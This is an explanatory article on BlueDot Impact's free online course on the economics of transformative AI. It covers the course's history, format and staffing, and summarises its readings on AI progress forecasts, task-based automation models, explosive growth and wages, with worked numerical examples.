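# BlueDot Impact's Economics of Transformative AI course

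## How the course began and how it was taught in early 2025

Economics of Transformative AI is a free online course for economists. The non-profit BlueDot Impact launched it in early 2025 as a full nine-week course and a five-day fast-track. The full course has five weeks of reading and discussion, followed by a four-week project. Both versions cover the effects that much more capable AI could have on work, wages, economic growth and the distribution of income.

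Transformative AI (TAI) here means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, whose paper on the subject is required reading in the course's second unit, call change on that scale "radically transformative AI". They compare plain transformative AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, according to a summary in BlueDot Impact's podcast, *BlueDot Narrated*. The difference would matter to an economist because the Industrial Revolution brought about the modern rate of economic growth, while electricity spread through economies that were already growing at something like that rate.

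### BlueDot Impact before the course

BlueDot began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. That year Jamie Bernardi, a machine learning engineer who had left industry to do safety research, started running the courses that became known as AI Safety Fundamentals. He recalled in a college magazine article, *Jamie Bernardi* (2023), that he meant to continue his research on the side, but demand grew and the courses displaced it. In August 2022 Bernardi and two co-founders set up BlueDot with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. BlueDot explained in *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* that it spun out of Cambridge Effective Altruism, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. BlueDot later shortened "AGI" to "AI" in the courses'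 name.

When BlueDot Impact introduced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum, it said it wanted more people working on the world's most pressing problems and described its courses as a way to help them switch careers. The economics course follows the same plan. Its page offers introductions to recruiters alongside the description of the reading.

BlueDot Impact also had its teaching method in place by then. Students work through a curriculum in small groups, called cohorts, and meet for live discussions led by a facilitator. In a blog post on its progress, BlueDot Impact said that at the start of 2023 it did not know whether students did the reading before a session and had only patchy attendance records. Over that year it built a website to track reading, a video system to track attendance and a tool to move people between cohorts. It said it could then launch a course every month, when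 launching one had previously taken four or five months. This partly explains how a small non-profit could add a course for economists so quickly.

BlueDot's first AI safety course, in 2022, had 400 participants. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us* page, it trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. For most of 2024, it offered courses only on AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), AI governance, and pandemics. In a job advert that spring, *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow*, BlueDot promised new courses on other important topics for 2025.

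Before the economics course, BlueDot ran a free introduction to transformative AI for three hours a day from 2 to 6 December 2024, which it advertised in *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course*. A later notice, *5-day Intro to Transformative AI course*, limited each run to 20 places. The five units of *Intro to Transformative AI* covered how AI systems work, what people are building and why, the promise of AI, its risks, and how to contribute to AI safety. Four of the eleven items in the economics course's first two units are required readings that also appear on the reading list for the introduction's *Unit 2*.

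### The February 2025 round

BlueDot Impact listed one confirmed round of the full course, for February 2025, and said it would likely run more. AI Safety Türkiye's *Newsletter 10* gave 13 February as the application deadline for the full course and said readers could apply for the fast-track at any time. The reading list fits an early 2025 start. Its first unit includes a news story about the $500 billion AI investment that President Trump announced on 21 January, so texts were still being chosen about three weeks before applications closed. On an undated recruitment page, BlueDot said it was looking for "Teaching Fellows" to guide the weekly discussions.

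On the page for the full course, *Economics of Transformative AI*, BlueDot Impact asked for a background in economics, through work, research or graduate study, and some concern about whether the economy is ready for transformative AI. It required no technical knowledge. It discouraged people who wanted a broad survey of AI's effects on society, or who wanted to learn programming or machine learning. Participants needed five free hours a week, a webcam, and English good enough to debate live.

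Phil Trammell, a Stanford economist whose survey of growth under transformative AI is required reading in two of BlueDot's units, was preparing an in-person summer course on much the same subject. When a forum reader asked whether the two courses were connected, Trammell replied that he had talked to BlueDot a little about content but that the two teams had worked independently. He described BlueDot's course as remote, based on readings and discussion, and "at least somewhat more broadly accessible", while Stanford's consisted mainly of lectures for graduate students in economics. The schedule in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Economics of Transformative AI* is consistent with this. It opens with an optional weekend on production functions and the basics of growth, then spends a week putting AI into standard growth models. Stanford's course was better suited to economists who wanted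 to derive the results, while BlueDot's let them learn what the debate was about without leaving their jobs.

### Nine weeks, step by step

In each of the first five weeks, participants studied alone for two to three hours and then joined a two-hour video call. Each call had a facilitator and about six participants, who worked through set activities together, with no lectures planned. BlueDot Impact offered evening and weekend slots. It gives each of the five units a one-line aim, and each unit's reading list includes an estimate of how long the required texts take.

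| Unit | Aim | Required texts | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Today's AI systems | How current systems work and what they can do | 7 | 1 h 30 min |
| 2. Projected AI progress | The path from current systems to transformative ones | 4 | 1 h 20 min |
| 3. Automation | Economic frameworks for what AI does to labour markets | 3 | 1 h 30 min |
| 4. Explosive growth | Whether AI could speed up economic growth | 4 | 1 h 40 min |
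| 5. Distribution | Who gains and who loses as AI spreads | 3 | 1 h 40 min |
| All five | | 21 | 7 h 40 min |

"Explosive growth", the title of the fourth unit, means growth of the world economy about ten times faster than today, around 30% a year.

Seven hours and 40 minutes is little time for a subject this large. Two of the 21 texts appear in both the third and fourth units, leaving 19 different texts, several of them long academic papers. A formal growth model takes more than half an hour to read properly, so participants presumably read extracts. For anyone who wanted the full theory, the optional lists contain another 35 entries, a third of them in the unit on explosive growth.

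The live calls took ten hours over the five weeks, more than the required reading. BlueDot estimated another ten to fifteen hours of private study, which left two to seven hours after the required reading for exercises and optional texts. At the stated pace of about five hours a week, the full nine weeks come to about 45 hours, of which the required reading is roughly a sixth. Because the course was based on discussion, much of its quality would have depended on who took part.

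Participants spent weeks six to nine on a project, either picking their own topic or taking one from a list of ideas that BlueDot thought valuable. BlueDot then grouped them with people doing similar work. Each person worked alone, for as long as they liked, and met the group once a week for one to two hours to go over progress and get feedback. At the end they shared the result with the rest of the course. BlueDot told applicants that top projects had led to jobs at leading AI companies or had directly influenced government policy. Those projects must have come from its other courses, since this one had not yet produced any.

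To earn a certificate, a participant had to attend at least four of the five discussions and submit a project. BlueDot set no grade or pass mark. People could also run the course without BlueDot, for instance at a workplace or student society, using the public curriculum and discussion guides.

The course was free, though at the end participants could pay what they felt it had been worth. BlueDot, which is funded by philanthropy, put its own cost at roughly £600 per participant and said that any payments would subsidise future places. The page for its five-day *AI Governance Fast-Track* has the same sentence with the same figure, so £600 looks like an average across BlueDot's courses and is a poor guide to the cost of this nine-week one.

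### The fast-track

BlueDot Impact's *Economics of TAI Fast-Track* lists 20 places in each run of the five-day version, enough for three or four groups of about six, with rolling applications. The full course had the same admission criteria but more content, longer discussions and the four-week project, which BlueDot called a "research and writing sprint". BlueDot's advert on an effective altruism opportunities board, *Economics of Transformative AI Fast-Track*, adds only that the five-day format suits people who thrive on "rapid, focused immersion".

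BlueDot did not publish a daily timetable for the economics fast-track, but the governance fast-track, which ran almost every week in January and February 2025, gives a fair idea of the format. Governance participants studied for two hours and joined a 90-minute discussion each day from Monday to Friday. BlueDot described this as "around 15 hours", though the daily figures add up to 17.5. Participants had to attend all five discussions and finish the reading to get a certificate. If the economics version worked the same way, it had 7.5 hours of discussion, compared with 10 in the full course, and participants had about a day to learn a theory of economic growth.

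### Who designed it and who taught it

Luke Drago led the design and implementation of the AI economics curriculum, according to the speaker notes for a later BlueDot event, *Planning a career in the age of A(G)I*. He was BlueDot's AI governance and AI economics lead, according to his profile at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety. Before BlueDot, he was on the leadership team of Encode, an AI policy organisation, and co-wrote its platform, *AI 2030*. The Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu endorsed the platform's economics section. Drago had also managed local election campaigns in North Carolina, and his degree was in history and politics from Oxford.

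Drago soon left to work full-time on how to keep people economically relevant once AGI exists. He co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that is also on the required list for the course's last unit, and then co-founded Workshop Labs, a company building AI models meant to serve their individual users. Workshop Labs has since joined the AI company Thinking Machines, where Drago is a member of technical staff.

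BlueDot promised applicants that "an expert in AI safety and economics" would lead their discussions, but no facilitator's name is public. For the alignment and governance courses, BlueDot Impact's *Why facilitate?* listed familiarity with the curriculum and some past work in a relevant area as requirements, with research experience a plus. New facilitators got two weeks of training in how to run a discussion and a step-by-step guide for each session. These are sensible standards for choosing discussion leaders, but they are lower than "expert" suggests. If BlueDot used them for the economics course too, some facilitators may have struggled to answer an economist's questions about a growth model.

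BlueDot created the Teaching Fellow role so that it could rely on fewer, more practised facilitators. An ordinary facilitator took one or two cohorts. In the 2024 alignment course, a Teaching Fellow took five to ten, helped the course designer improve the material, and earned between £4,900 and £9,600 a round. BlueDot also wanted Fellows for its short courses, and the recruitment page for its five-day AI safety courses is almost word for word the same as the economics one. Neither page gives a rate of pay. At the ordinary rates for alignment and governance (£80 for a discussion unit, £60 for a project week), one economics group would have cost £640 to lead. That is a little over £100 for each of six participants, so most of the £600, if that figure applies here, went on something other than facilitation.

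BlueDot has not published how many cohorts of the course ran, how many people applied, or how many finished, though it has published such figures for other courses. Adam Jones's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (2024) reports that 50% of participants completed a project, up from 36% in the March round, and that 67% attended the eighth session. No such review of the economics course is public, and neither is any participant's account of it. Almost everything known about the teaching therefore comes from what BlueDot told applicants to expect, and the actual teaching may have differed.

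The closest thing to a list of participants is the byline of one research post, but the five people named there may not have taken the course. *Evaluating the Risk of Job Displacement by Transformative AI Automation* (Ajimoti, Tomaz and colleagues, 2025) covers Brazil and was part of research on the economics of TAI by BlueDot and Apart Research, a group that organises AI safety hackathons. The two organisations held a research sprint in April 2025 that was open to economists in general, according to the invitation to BlueDot Impact's *Economics of Transformative AI Hackathon*.

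## What the course taught about AI progress and automation

The counts of 19 distinct required texts and 35 optional entries come from stored copies of the unit pages dated between October 2025 and June 2026. The first cohort may have had a slightly different list.

Units 1 and 2 cover what AI could do in early 2025 and how far it might go. The other three units cover how very capable AI would affect the economy. An economist who finished the first two units doubting that AI could become that capable would have had little reason to care about the rest, so the quality of the technical readings matters a lot.

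### How models learn, and RE-Bench

BlueDot Impact opens Unit 1 with a beginner's guide to how AI learns. A language model is a huge network of adjustable numbers. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the model has learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Nobody programs these skills one at a time, so a single training run can improve a model's work in law, accounting and programming, whereas earlier automation mostly arrived one machine and one job at a time.

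The unit then covers the speed of AI progress, using two visual explainers and an essay on AI insiders' predictions. It also covers manual work, using Physical Intelligence's announcement of π0, a model that controls robots.

RE-Bench tests whether AI can do AI research, which makes it the unit's most important reading for the argument that follows. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published it in late 2024. It has seven open-ended engineering problems in machine learning, such as making a program run faster without changing its results. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and set AI agents the same problems. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

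The agents of 2024 were fast but gained much less from extra time than people did. Whether that was alarming or reassuring depended on how quickly the crossover point would move, and Unit 2 includes a forecast of this.

### Counting the OOMs

Two of the four required texts for Unit 2 are consecutive chapters of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. A third explains scaling laws, which Aschenbrenner relies on. Each time developers train a model with ten times as much computing power ("compute"), and increase its size and data to match, its prediction error falls by roughly the same proportion.

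In "From GPT-4 to AGI: Counting the OOMs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner turns this into a forecast. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. He adds the OOMs from extra compute to the OOMs from better algorithms, which let developers reach the same performance with less compute. The sum is the growth in "effective compute".

| Source of growth | OOMs, GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019 to 2023) | OOMs forecast for the next four years |
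|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

Aschenbrenner says the first jump took models from preschooler level to the level of a smart high-school student. Another jump of the same size by the end of 2027 could take them to PhD level or beyond.

The best guess of five orders of magnitude (OOMs), a 100,000-fold increase, is a little high. Aschenbrenner puts each trend at about half an OOM a year, which gives four OOMs in four years, a 10,000-fold increase. Reaching five takes the upper compute estimate, a training cluster costing more than $100 billion, which Aschenbrenner calls only "plausible".

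The third part of Aschenbrenner's forecast, which is harder to measure in OOMs, is "unhobbling", or removing the limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, lets a model work through a problem step by step instead of answering immediately. On METR's agent tasks, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%. The version OpenAI released scored 20%, and better training and tools later raised the score to nearly 40%.

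Aschenbrenner expected the biggest gain of this kind to come from letting models think for longer. If a person thinks at 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently equal a few minutes of human thought, and several million equal months. A model that could use millions of tokens well and operate a computer would resemble a "drop-in remote worker". Aschenbrenner thought companies could adopt such a worker faster than today's tools because they wouldn't have to redesign their workflows first.

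The argument is weakest in the step from effective compute to jobs. Scaling laws predict how well a model predicts text, but not how many more orders of magnitude of effective compute it would need to work as well as a good colleague. Aschenbrenner relies on the school-age comparison for this step, and concedes that it is highly imperfect. He also acknowledges that the error bars are large and that developers were running out of internet text to train on, which could stall progress altogether.

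The other chapter on the list, about the intelligence explosion, argues that once AI can do the work of an AI researcher, a company can run millions of copies, and these might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of progress would make algorithms 100,000 times more efficient. Progress could only speed up this much if it is limited mainly by the number of researchers. If experiments need computing power and the supply of chips grows slowly, a million extra researchers will spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

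The main dissenting reading, Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang's "Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve", is optional. It was published in *The Gradient* in June 2023, according to the syllabus *The political economy of AI*, which also assigns it. Ramani and Wang argue that the hardest problems limit AI's economic effect. When some tasks become cheap, a growing share of the economy's effort goes to the tasks that haven't, and those tasks then limit how fast the economy grows. They add that robotics and other technical problems remain hard, and that regulation and slow-moving companies delay even technology that works.

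This is an economist's objection, so it's odd that BlueDot made it optional reading in a course for economists. The required texts in Unit 2 included two chapters by one enthusiast but nothing by a sceptic.

### The forecast after almost two years

Aschenbrenner's forecast has held up better than many economists would have guessed in early 2025. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern". This system does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. The company aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, a little after Aschenbrenner's date.

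OpenAI followed in November with a second report under the same main title. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the agents may have improved more or less than these numbers suggest.

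The success rate still falls as tasks get longer, much as it did in RE-Bench, but it rose faster on the longer tasks. It also varies widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. In a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. People tend to offer more in a hypothetical than they would in a real choice, but the answer still suggests that researchers value the agents highly.

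OpenAI's evidence also partly supports Ramani and Wang. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and planning makes up only a tiny part of what the agents write. In the September report, OpenAI expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks, with computing power as a further limit. This is the mechanism the dissenters describe, occurring inside an AI company. It hasn't prevented rapid progress so far, but it could still prevent an intelligence explosion.

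Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They warn that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure, which makes the exact pace of progress harder to establish. RE-Bench's headline result is out of date for a cohort reading it today, because it concerns models from 2024.

### Tasks, wages and the labour share

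When an AI agent does one part of a job well and another badly, it is hard to predict which jobs will disappear. Unit 3 deals with this by analyzing tasks instead of whole jobs. Its central text is *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018). The other two required texts, Trammell and Korinek's review of growth theory and *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, come up again in Unit 4.

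Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model orders all the tasks in the economy from simplest to most complex. Machines can do the tasks below some threshold, and only people can do those above it. People's advantage over machines grows with complexity. For a task below the threshold, a firm either rents a machine or pays a worker to produce the same output, whichever is cheaper.

When automation raises the threshold, machines take over tasks that people used to do. More workers then compete for the remaining tasks, and this displacement pushes wages down. Production also becomes cheaper and output grows, which raises demand for the tasks people still do and pushes wages up. Wages can rise or fall overall, but the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, falls either way.

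If this were all that happened, centuries of automation should have left workers with very little. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the economy also creates new, complex tasks in which people have the advantage, and that these raise wages, employment and the labour share. The race in the title is between automation and the creation of new tasks.

Automation and the creation of new tasks can stay in balance, because automation reduces the cost of producing with labour. Cheaper labour makes further automation less profitable and new tasks for people more profitable, so firms shift their research towards new tasks. In a plain-language brief for MIT that year, Acemoglu and Restrepo noted that this force is not guaranteed to be strong enough. In the model, if capital stays cheap enough relative to wages, machines eventually do everything.

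A stripped-down task model shows what decides the wage. Let machines do a share f of all tasks and people the rest. Spread K units of capital evenly over the machines' tasks and L workers evenly over the people's tasks. Output is then

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1−f))^(1−f)

In a competitive market each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is (1−f)Y/L. The labour share is therefore simply 1−f. With one worker (L = 1), the results are:

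| Capital (K) | Share of tasks automated (f) | Output (Y) | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 50% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 10.4 | 20% | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 65.7 | 20% | 13.1 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 96.9 | 5% | 4.8 |

Raising f from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the labour share from 50% to 20%, so output has to rise to two and a half times its original level to keep the wage the same. With 10 units of capital, output grows by about two-thirds and the wage falls by a third. With 100 units, output more than triples and the wage rises. The wage stays the same at about 40 units. Plentiful capital helps the worker because each automated task gets a lot of machines, so automating it raises output a lot.

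The table holds capital fixed, but in a real economy investment would respond to automation. In the 10-unit case, automation raises the return on each unit of capital from about 0.32 to 0.83, which gives investors a strong reason to build more machines. As they do, the economy moves towards the 100-unit case and the wage recovers. If automation reaches 95% before investment catches up, as in the last row, the wage drops to 4.8, and capital would have to almost triple to bring it back to 13.1. The effect on workers therefore depends on how fast automation spreads compared with how fast capital accumulates.

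New tasks for people reduce f in this formula, which raises the labour share again. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people start with an advantage in the newest and most complex tasks, as they have with past technologies. A transformative AI that learned new tasks as quickly as people do, at lower cost, would take them over from the start, so creating more tasks would no longer help workers. The 2018 model can represent this case, but its reassuring result about balance doesn't apply there.

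### What people use AI for, and what it can finish

BlueDot Impact's optional list for Unit 3 includes *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of actual AI use. The team, from Anthropic, used an automated tool to match a million conversations with the company's Claude chatbot from December 2024 and January 2025 to the nearly 20,000 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The team counted a task as involving AI use if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.

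Computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the conversations, followed by arts, design and media with 10.3%. About 36% of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only 4% showed it in three-quarters or more. Physical therapists, for instance, showed AI use in 25% of their tasks, which covered research and patient education but not hands-on treatment. Use was highest in fairly well-paid jobs such as programming, and low among both the lowest-paid workers, such as waiters, and the highest-paid, such as anaesthetists.

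People worked with Claude in 57% of the conversations, for example by revising a draft together or learning something, and handed over the task in the other 43%. The simple task model assigns each task to either a person or a machine, so it leaves out this kind of collaboration and may overstate displacement where AI mostly makes workers faster.

These figures measure interest in AI better than its economic effect. Handa and colleagues could not see what people did with the answers or tell whether they were asking for work. Someone asking about nutrition, for example, could be a dietitian or a person planning their own meals. The study also left out business customers, who seem the most likely to automate work in bulk. BlueDot Impact dropped the study and the other optional text on generative AI from the fast-track's list, so Unit 3 of the fast-track was almost entirely theory.

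*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which appeared after the first cohort had finished, tested automation more directly. The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers and assembled 240 complete projects, most of them from Upwork, in areas such as game development, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents received the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

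In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A participant who learned in 2025 that AI helps with parts of jobs but rarely finishes a whole one would have to revise that view for much freelance work.

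The 41.3% is not a value for f, even for remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to a client, which probably raised the agents' score, and back-end programming, which probably lowered it. A firm that hands all its projects to agents also still has to find out which four in ten are good enough. In the study, trained people did this by comparing the agents' work with a professional's finished version. An ordinary client has no such version, so someone has to be able to recognise good work without one. For now, that checking is a new task for people, of the kind Acemoglu and Restrepo had in mind.

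## What the course taught about growth, distribution and power

As long as people have to check what AI produces, the supply of people limits how much an economy can make. Unit 4 is about what would happen to growth without that limit. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, so it doubles roughly every 23 years. At 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, it would double every 2.6 years. Tom Davidson's 2021 research summary for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy illustrates the pace with electrification, which took from 1880 to 1950 in Britain and the United States. At ten times the speed, it would have taken seven years.

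### Why growth once kept speeding up

Ten thousand years ago the world economy took about 3,000 years to double, though data that old are very rough. By 1900 it took 20 to 30 years. Some prominent growth economists explain this acceleration with a feedback loop. People have ideas, such as a better way to farm. Better farming feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. If every 100 ideas double the population, a small population might need 3,000 years for one doubling, 1,000 for the next and 300 for the one after.

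The loop broke when people in richer countries began having fewer children even as their incomes rose. Ideas then made people richer instead of more numerous. In the required reading *1960* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander dates the break to around 1960, when world population began to fall behind a curve that the scientist Heinz von Foerster had fitted to it, which reached infinity in 2026. Davidson puts the break at about 1880, when the change began in rich countries. The two dates are compatible because poorer countries were catching up, which kept world growth rising until 1960.

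AI could restore the loop. A country can't quickly turn extra output into more human researchers, but it can turn that output into chips. If AI systems running on those chips do research as well as people, more output leads to more researchers and more ideas, which raise output again.

The weight this deserves depends on whether the loop drove the earlier acceleration. Davidson cites a study of five regions that developed in isolation, in which the ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched the ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. An exact match would happen by chance once in 120 times, but the sample is only five regions. Many economists instead see the Industrial Revolution as a one-off change in how people produced things. On that view, history gives less reason to expect AI to speed up growth.

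### What AI would have to automate

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the argument into standard growth models. They revised the paper in September 2025, so BlueDot's first cohort must have read an earlier version. For research, their starting point is

growth rate of A = constant × L^λ / A^β

A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. λ measures how much adding researchers helps, and is below 1 if they get in each other's way. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. An estimate for the US economy puts λ/β at about 1/3, which means that technology can keep growing only if the number of researchers keeps growing too.

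If AI takes over research but people are still essential for making everything else, capital replaces L in the equation. Capital grows in line with output, and output grows in line with A, so the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). With λ smaller than β, the exponent is negative and growth still slows unless the population grows. Automated research raises long-run technology growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Growth could be fast at first, though. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers.

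Automating production has a much bigger effect. If machines can replace people completely, output is

Y = AK + BL

Here K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and B is what each worker produces. A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 1.5 and owners reinvest a fifth of the output, the stock of machines grows by 30% a year before wear and tear, without any new ideas. Labour's share of output, BL/Y, shrinks towards zero. If A also rises, growth keeps accelerating.

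Land and other natural resources slow this down, but perhaps not by much, since they account for less than 5% of output. In Trammell and Korinek's version with fixed resources, long-run growth is the growth rate of technology divided by one minus capital's share. Automation raises that share from 33% to 95%, so technology that improves by 1% a year would produce annual growth of 20% instead of 1.5%.

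When AI does both research and production, the loop feeds itself if λ/β plus the returns to capital exceeds 1. With λ/β at 1/3, the returns to capital must exceed about two-thirds. They are well below that today because machines need workers, but full automation would raise them well above it.

The 1/3 is an average over the whole economy and may be too low for the research that matters most. Trammell and Korinek report about 5 for semiconductors, if that industry gained nothing from research elsewhere, and more than 1 for software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds on such differences by modeling how research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive. In this model, growth explodes if these spillovers and the extra research that higher output pays for together outweigh diminishing returns. In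 a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

A singularity here means infinite output, which is impossible, so the six years are best read as the time until the model stops applying. The result is still a real change from the one-sector version, in which automating research alone had fairly little effect. It also depends on the assumption that automation spreads fast enough to stay ahead of bottlenecks, which can't be derived from the model.

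### Putting numbers on the case for 30%

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) offers three arguments for explosive growth and tests them against nine objections. It starts with the same feedback loop and, using an estimate of 0.32 for λ/β, puts the threshold for the returns to capital at 0.68.

They then assume no technological progress and ask how fast the AI workforce could grow. Matching the brain's computation, at a best guess of 10^15 operations a second, would cost about $15,000 per AI worker at the hardware prices they used. Growth passes 30% if a worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save. At a saving rate of 20%, that limit is also $15,000, and the estimated cost leaves out robot bodies. If the brain does ten times as much computation, which is at the higher end of the estimates, the argument fails at those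 prices, though it would eventually hold as hardware prices fell.

The remaining argument is that even a one-off jump in output could be large enough to count as explosive growth. If AI makes all but a fraction f of tasks extremely cheap, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is more negative the harder it is to substitute one task for another. With 10% of tasks left for people and ρ at −1, output rises 100-fold. At 30% growth a year, that rise takes about 18 years, so a slower transition wouldn't count as explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument, partly because the formula is based on an infinite supply of AI labour.

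Regulation is the easiest of the nine objections to imagine. Governments could restrict large training runs or require human supervision in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the rewards for allowing AI would be huge and that any country holding back would worry about its rivals. They point out that Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and that smugglers defeated the ban well before its repeal in the 1840s. That example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading abroad. It is weaker evidence that a government can't slow a technology's use at home, because hospitals and courts are much easier to inspect than smuggled goods.

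Another objection is that land, energy or factories will run short. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the world could use about 1,000 times as much energy as it does now and build on roughly 100 times as much land before reaching hard limits. Factories might be a tighter constraint, because building them takes time. China's fastest growth was about 15% a year, and they think AI could help double that. This is their least convincing reply, because it relies on building faster than any economy ever has.

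Automation could also be slow. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread over 80 years is only about 12% growth a year. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that more than 30 to 40 years could pass between the first large effects of AI and full automation, and over that period the same rise would average close to 30% a year. They add that the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable, because they are bottlenecks for everything else, so growth would be concentrated near the end.

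AI that doesn't reliably do what people want is a bigger problem for explosive growth. If people have to supervise a quarter of all tasks, and tasks are very hard to substitute for one another, output rises only eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu admit this could plausibly block explosive growth, but they think both assumptions are pessimistic.

They rate all nine objections "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed, but put the chance of explosive growth this century, given AGI, at about even. These judgments can be compatible because nine unlikely obstacles can add up, and the models may fail outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth, given human-level AI, at a little over one in three.

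### A forecast of 3 to 9 points a year

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, also required, gives a much lower forecast. It predicts that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points a year to growth for 20 years after significant automation. By comparison, steam added 0.2 points a year to British productivity growth for 20 years and then 0.38 for another 20.

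The estimate covers only work that people can do on a computer. In the lower case, the estimate is 3.5% a year, assuming AI can do 20% of tasks, costs $40 an hour and is a poor substitute for work done in person. In the upper case, it is 12.2%, assuming AI can do 30% of tasks, costs $10 an hour and is a good substitute. The final range is about a quarter lower, partly because of the bottlenecks that Ramani and Wang describe, and partly because people spend more on things like healthcare and housing, where productivity grows slowly, as they get richer.

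This disagrees with Erdil and Besiroglu less than it seems to. In their formula, output only doubles if 70% of tasks are left for people and ρ stays at −1. Over 20 years, that is growth of 3.6% a year. The two readings differ mostly on whether AI can do physical work, so an economist choosing between them should look at robots first.

Inference Magazine also builds on the worry that a shortage of computing power would hold back an intelligence explosion. It argues that every copy of an AI researcher uses computing power that experiments need, so an AI company should run no copies unless their ideas are better than those of the best human researchers. OpenAI's heavy use of agents in 2026 suggests that this claim was too strong, since agents can save researchers' time without having better ideas.

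### Wages on the way to AGI

Unit 5 covers what happens to workers, which rapid growth alone doesn't determine. One of the unit's three required texts, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the transition to AGI*, uses a task model to examine how wages change as machines become able to do more, and eventually all, human work.

A small example based on the version in Trammell and Korinek's review shows the mechanism. Machines can do a share b of tasks, people do the rest, and tasks are hard to substitute for one another (ρ is −1 again). Output is

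Y = 1 / (b²/K + (1−b)²/L)

With one worker, who earns what one more worker would add to output, the results are:

| Tasks machines can do | Output, 10 units of capital | Wage | Output, 100 units of capital | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 21.6 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 55.2 | 30.5 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 101.0 | 1.0 |

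Automation raises wages at first because workers concentrate on the few tasks that limit production. Later, wages fall as too many workers crowd into too few tasks. Eventually they compete directly with machines and earn only what a machine could produce in their place. More capital raises the peak in wages and delays the fall, but doesn't prevent it.

Korinek and Suh's scenarios differ in how fast automation moves compared with investment. If automation is slow enough, capital keeps up and wages can keep rising. If machines become capable of all work within a limited time, wages rise, then fall and stay low. If automation advances quickly and then stalls with some work still left for people, wages drop sharply and recover later. Workers can't tell which path the economy is on just from seeing wages rise early on.

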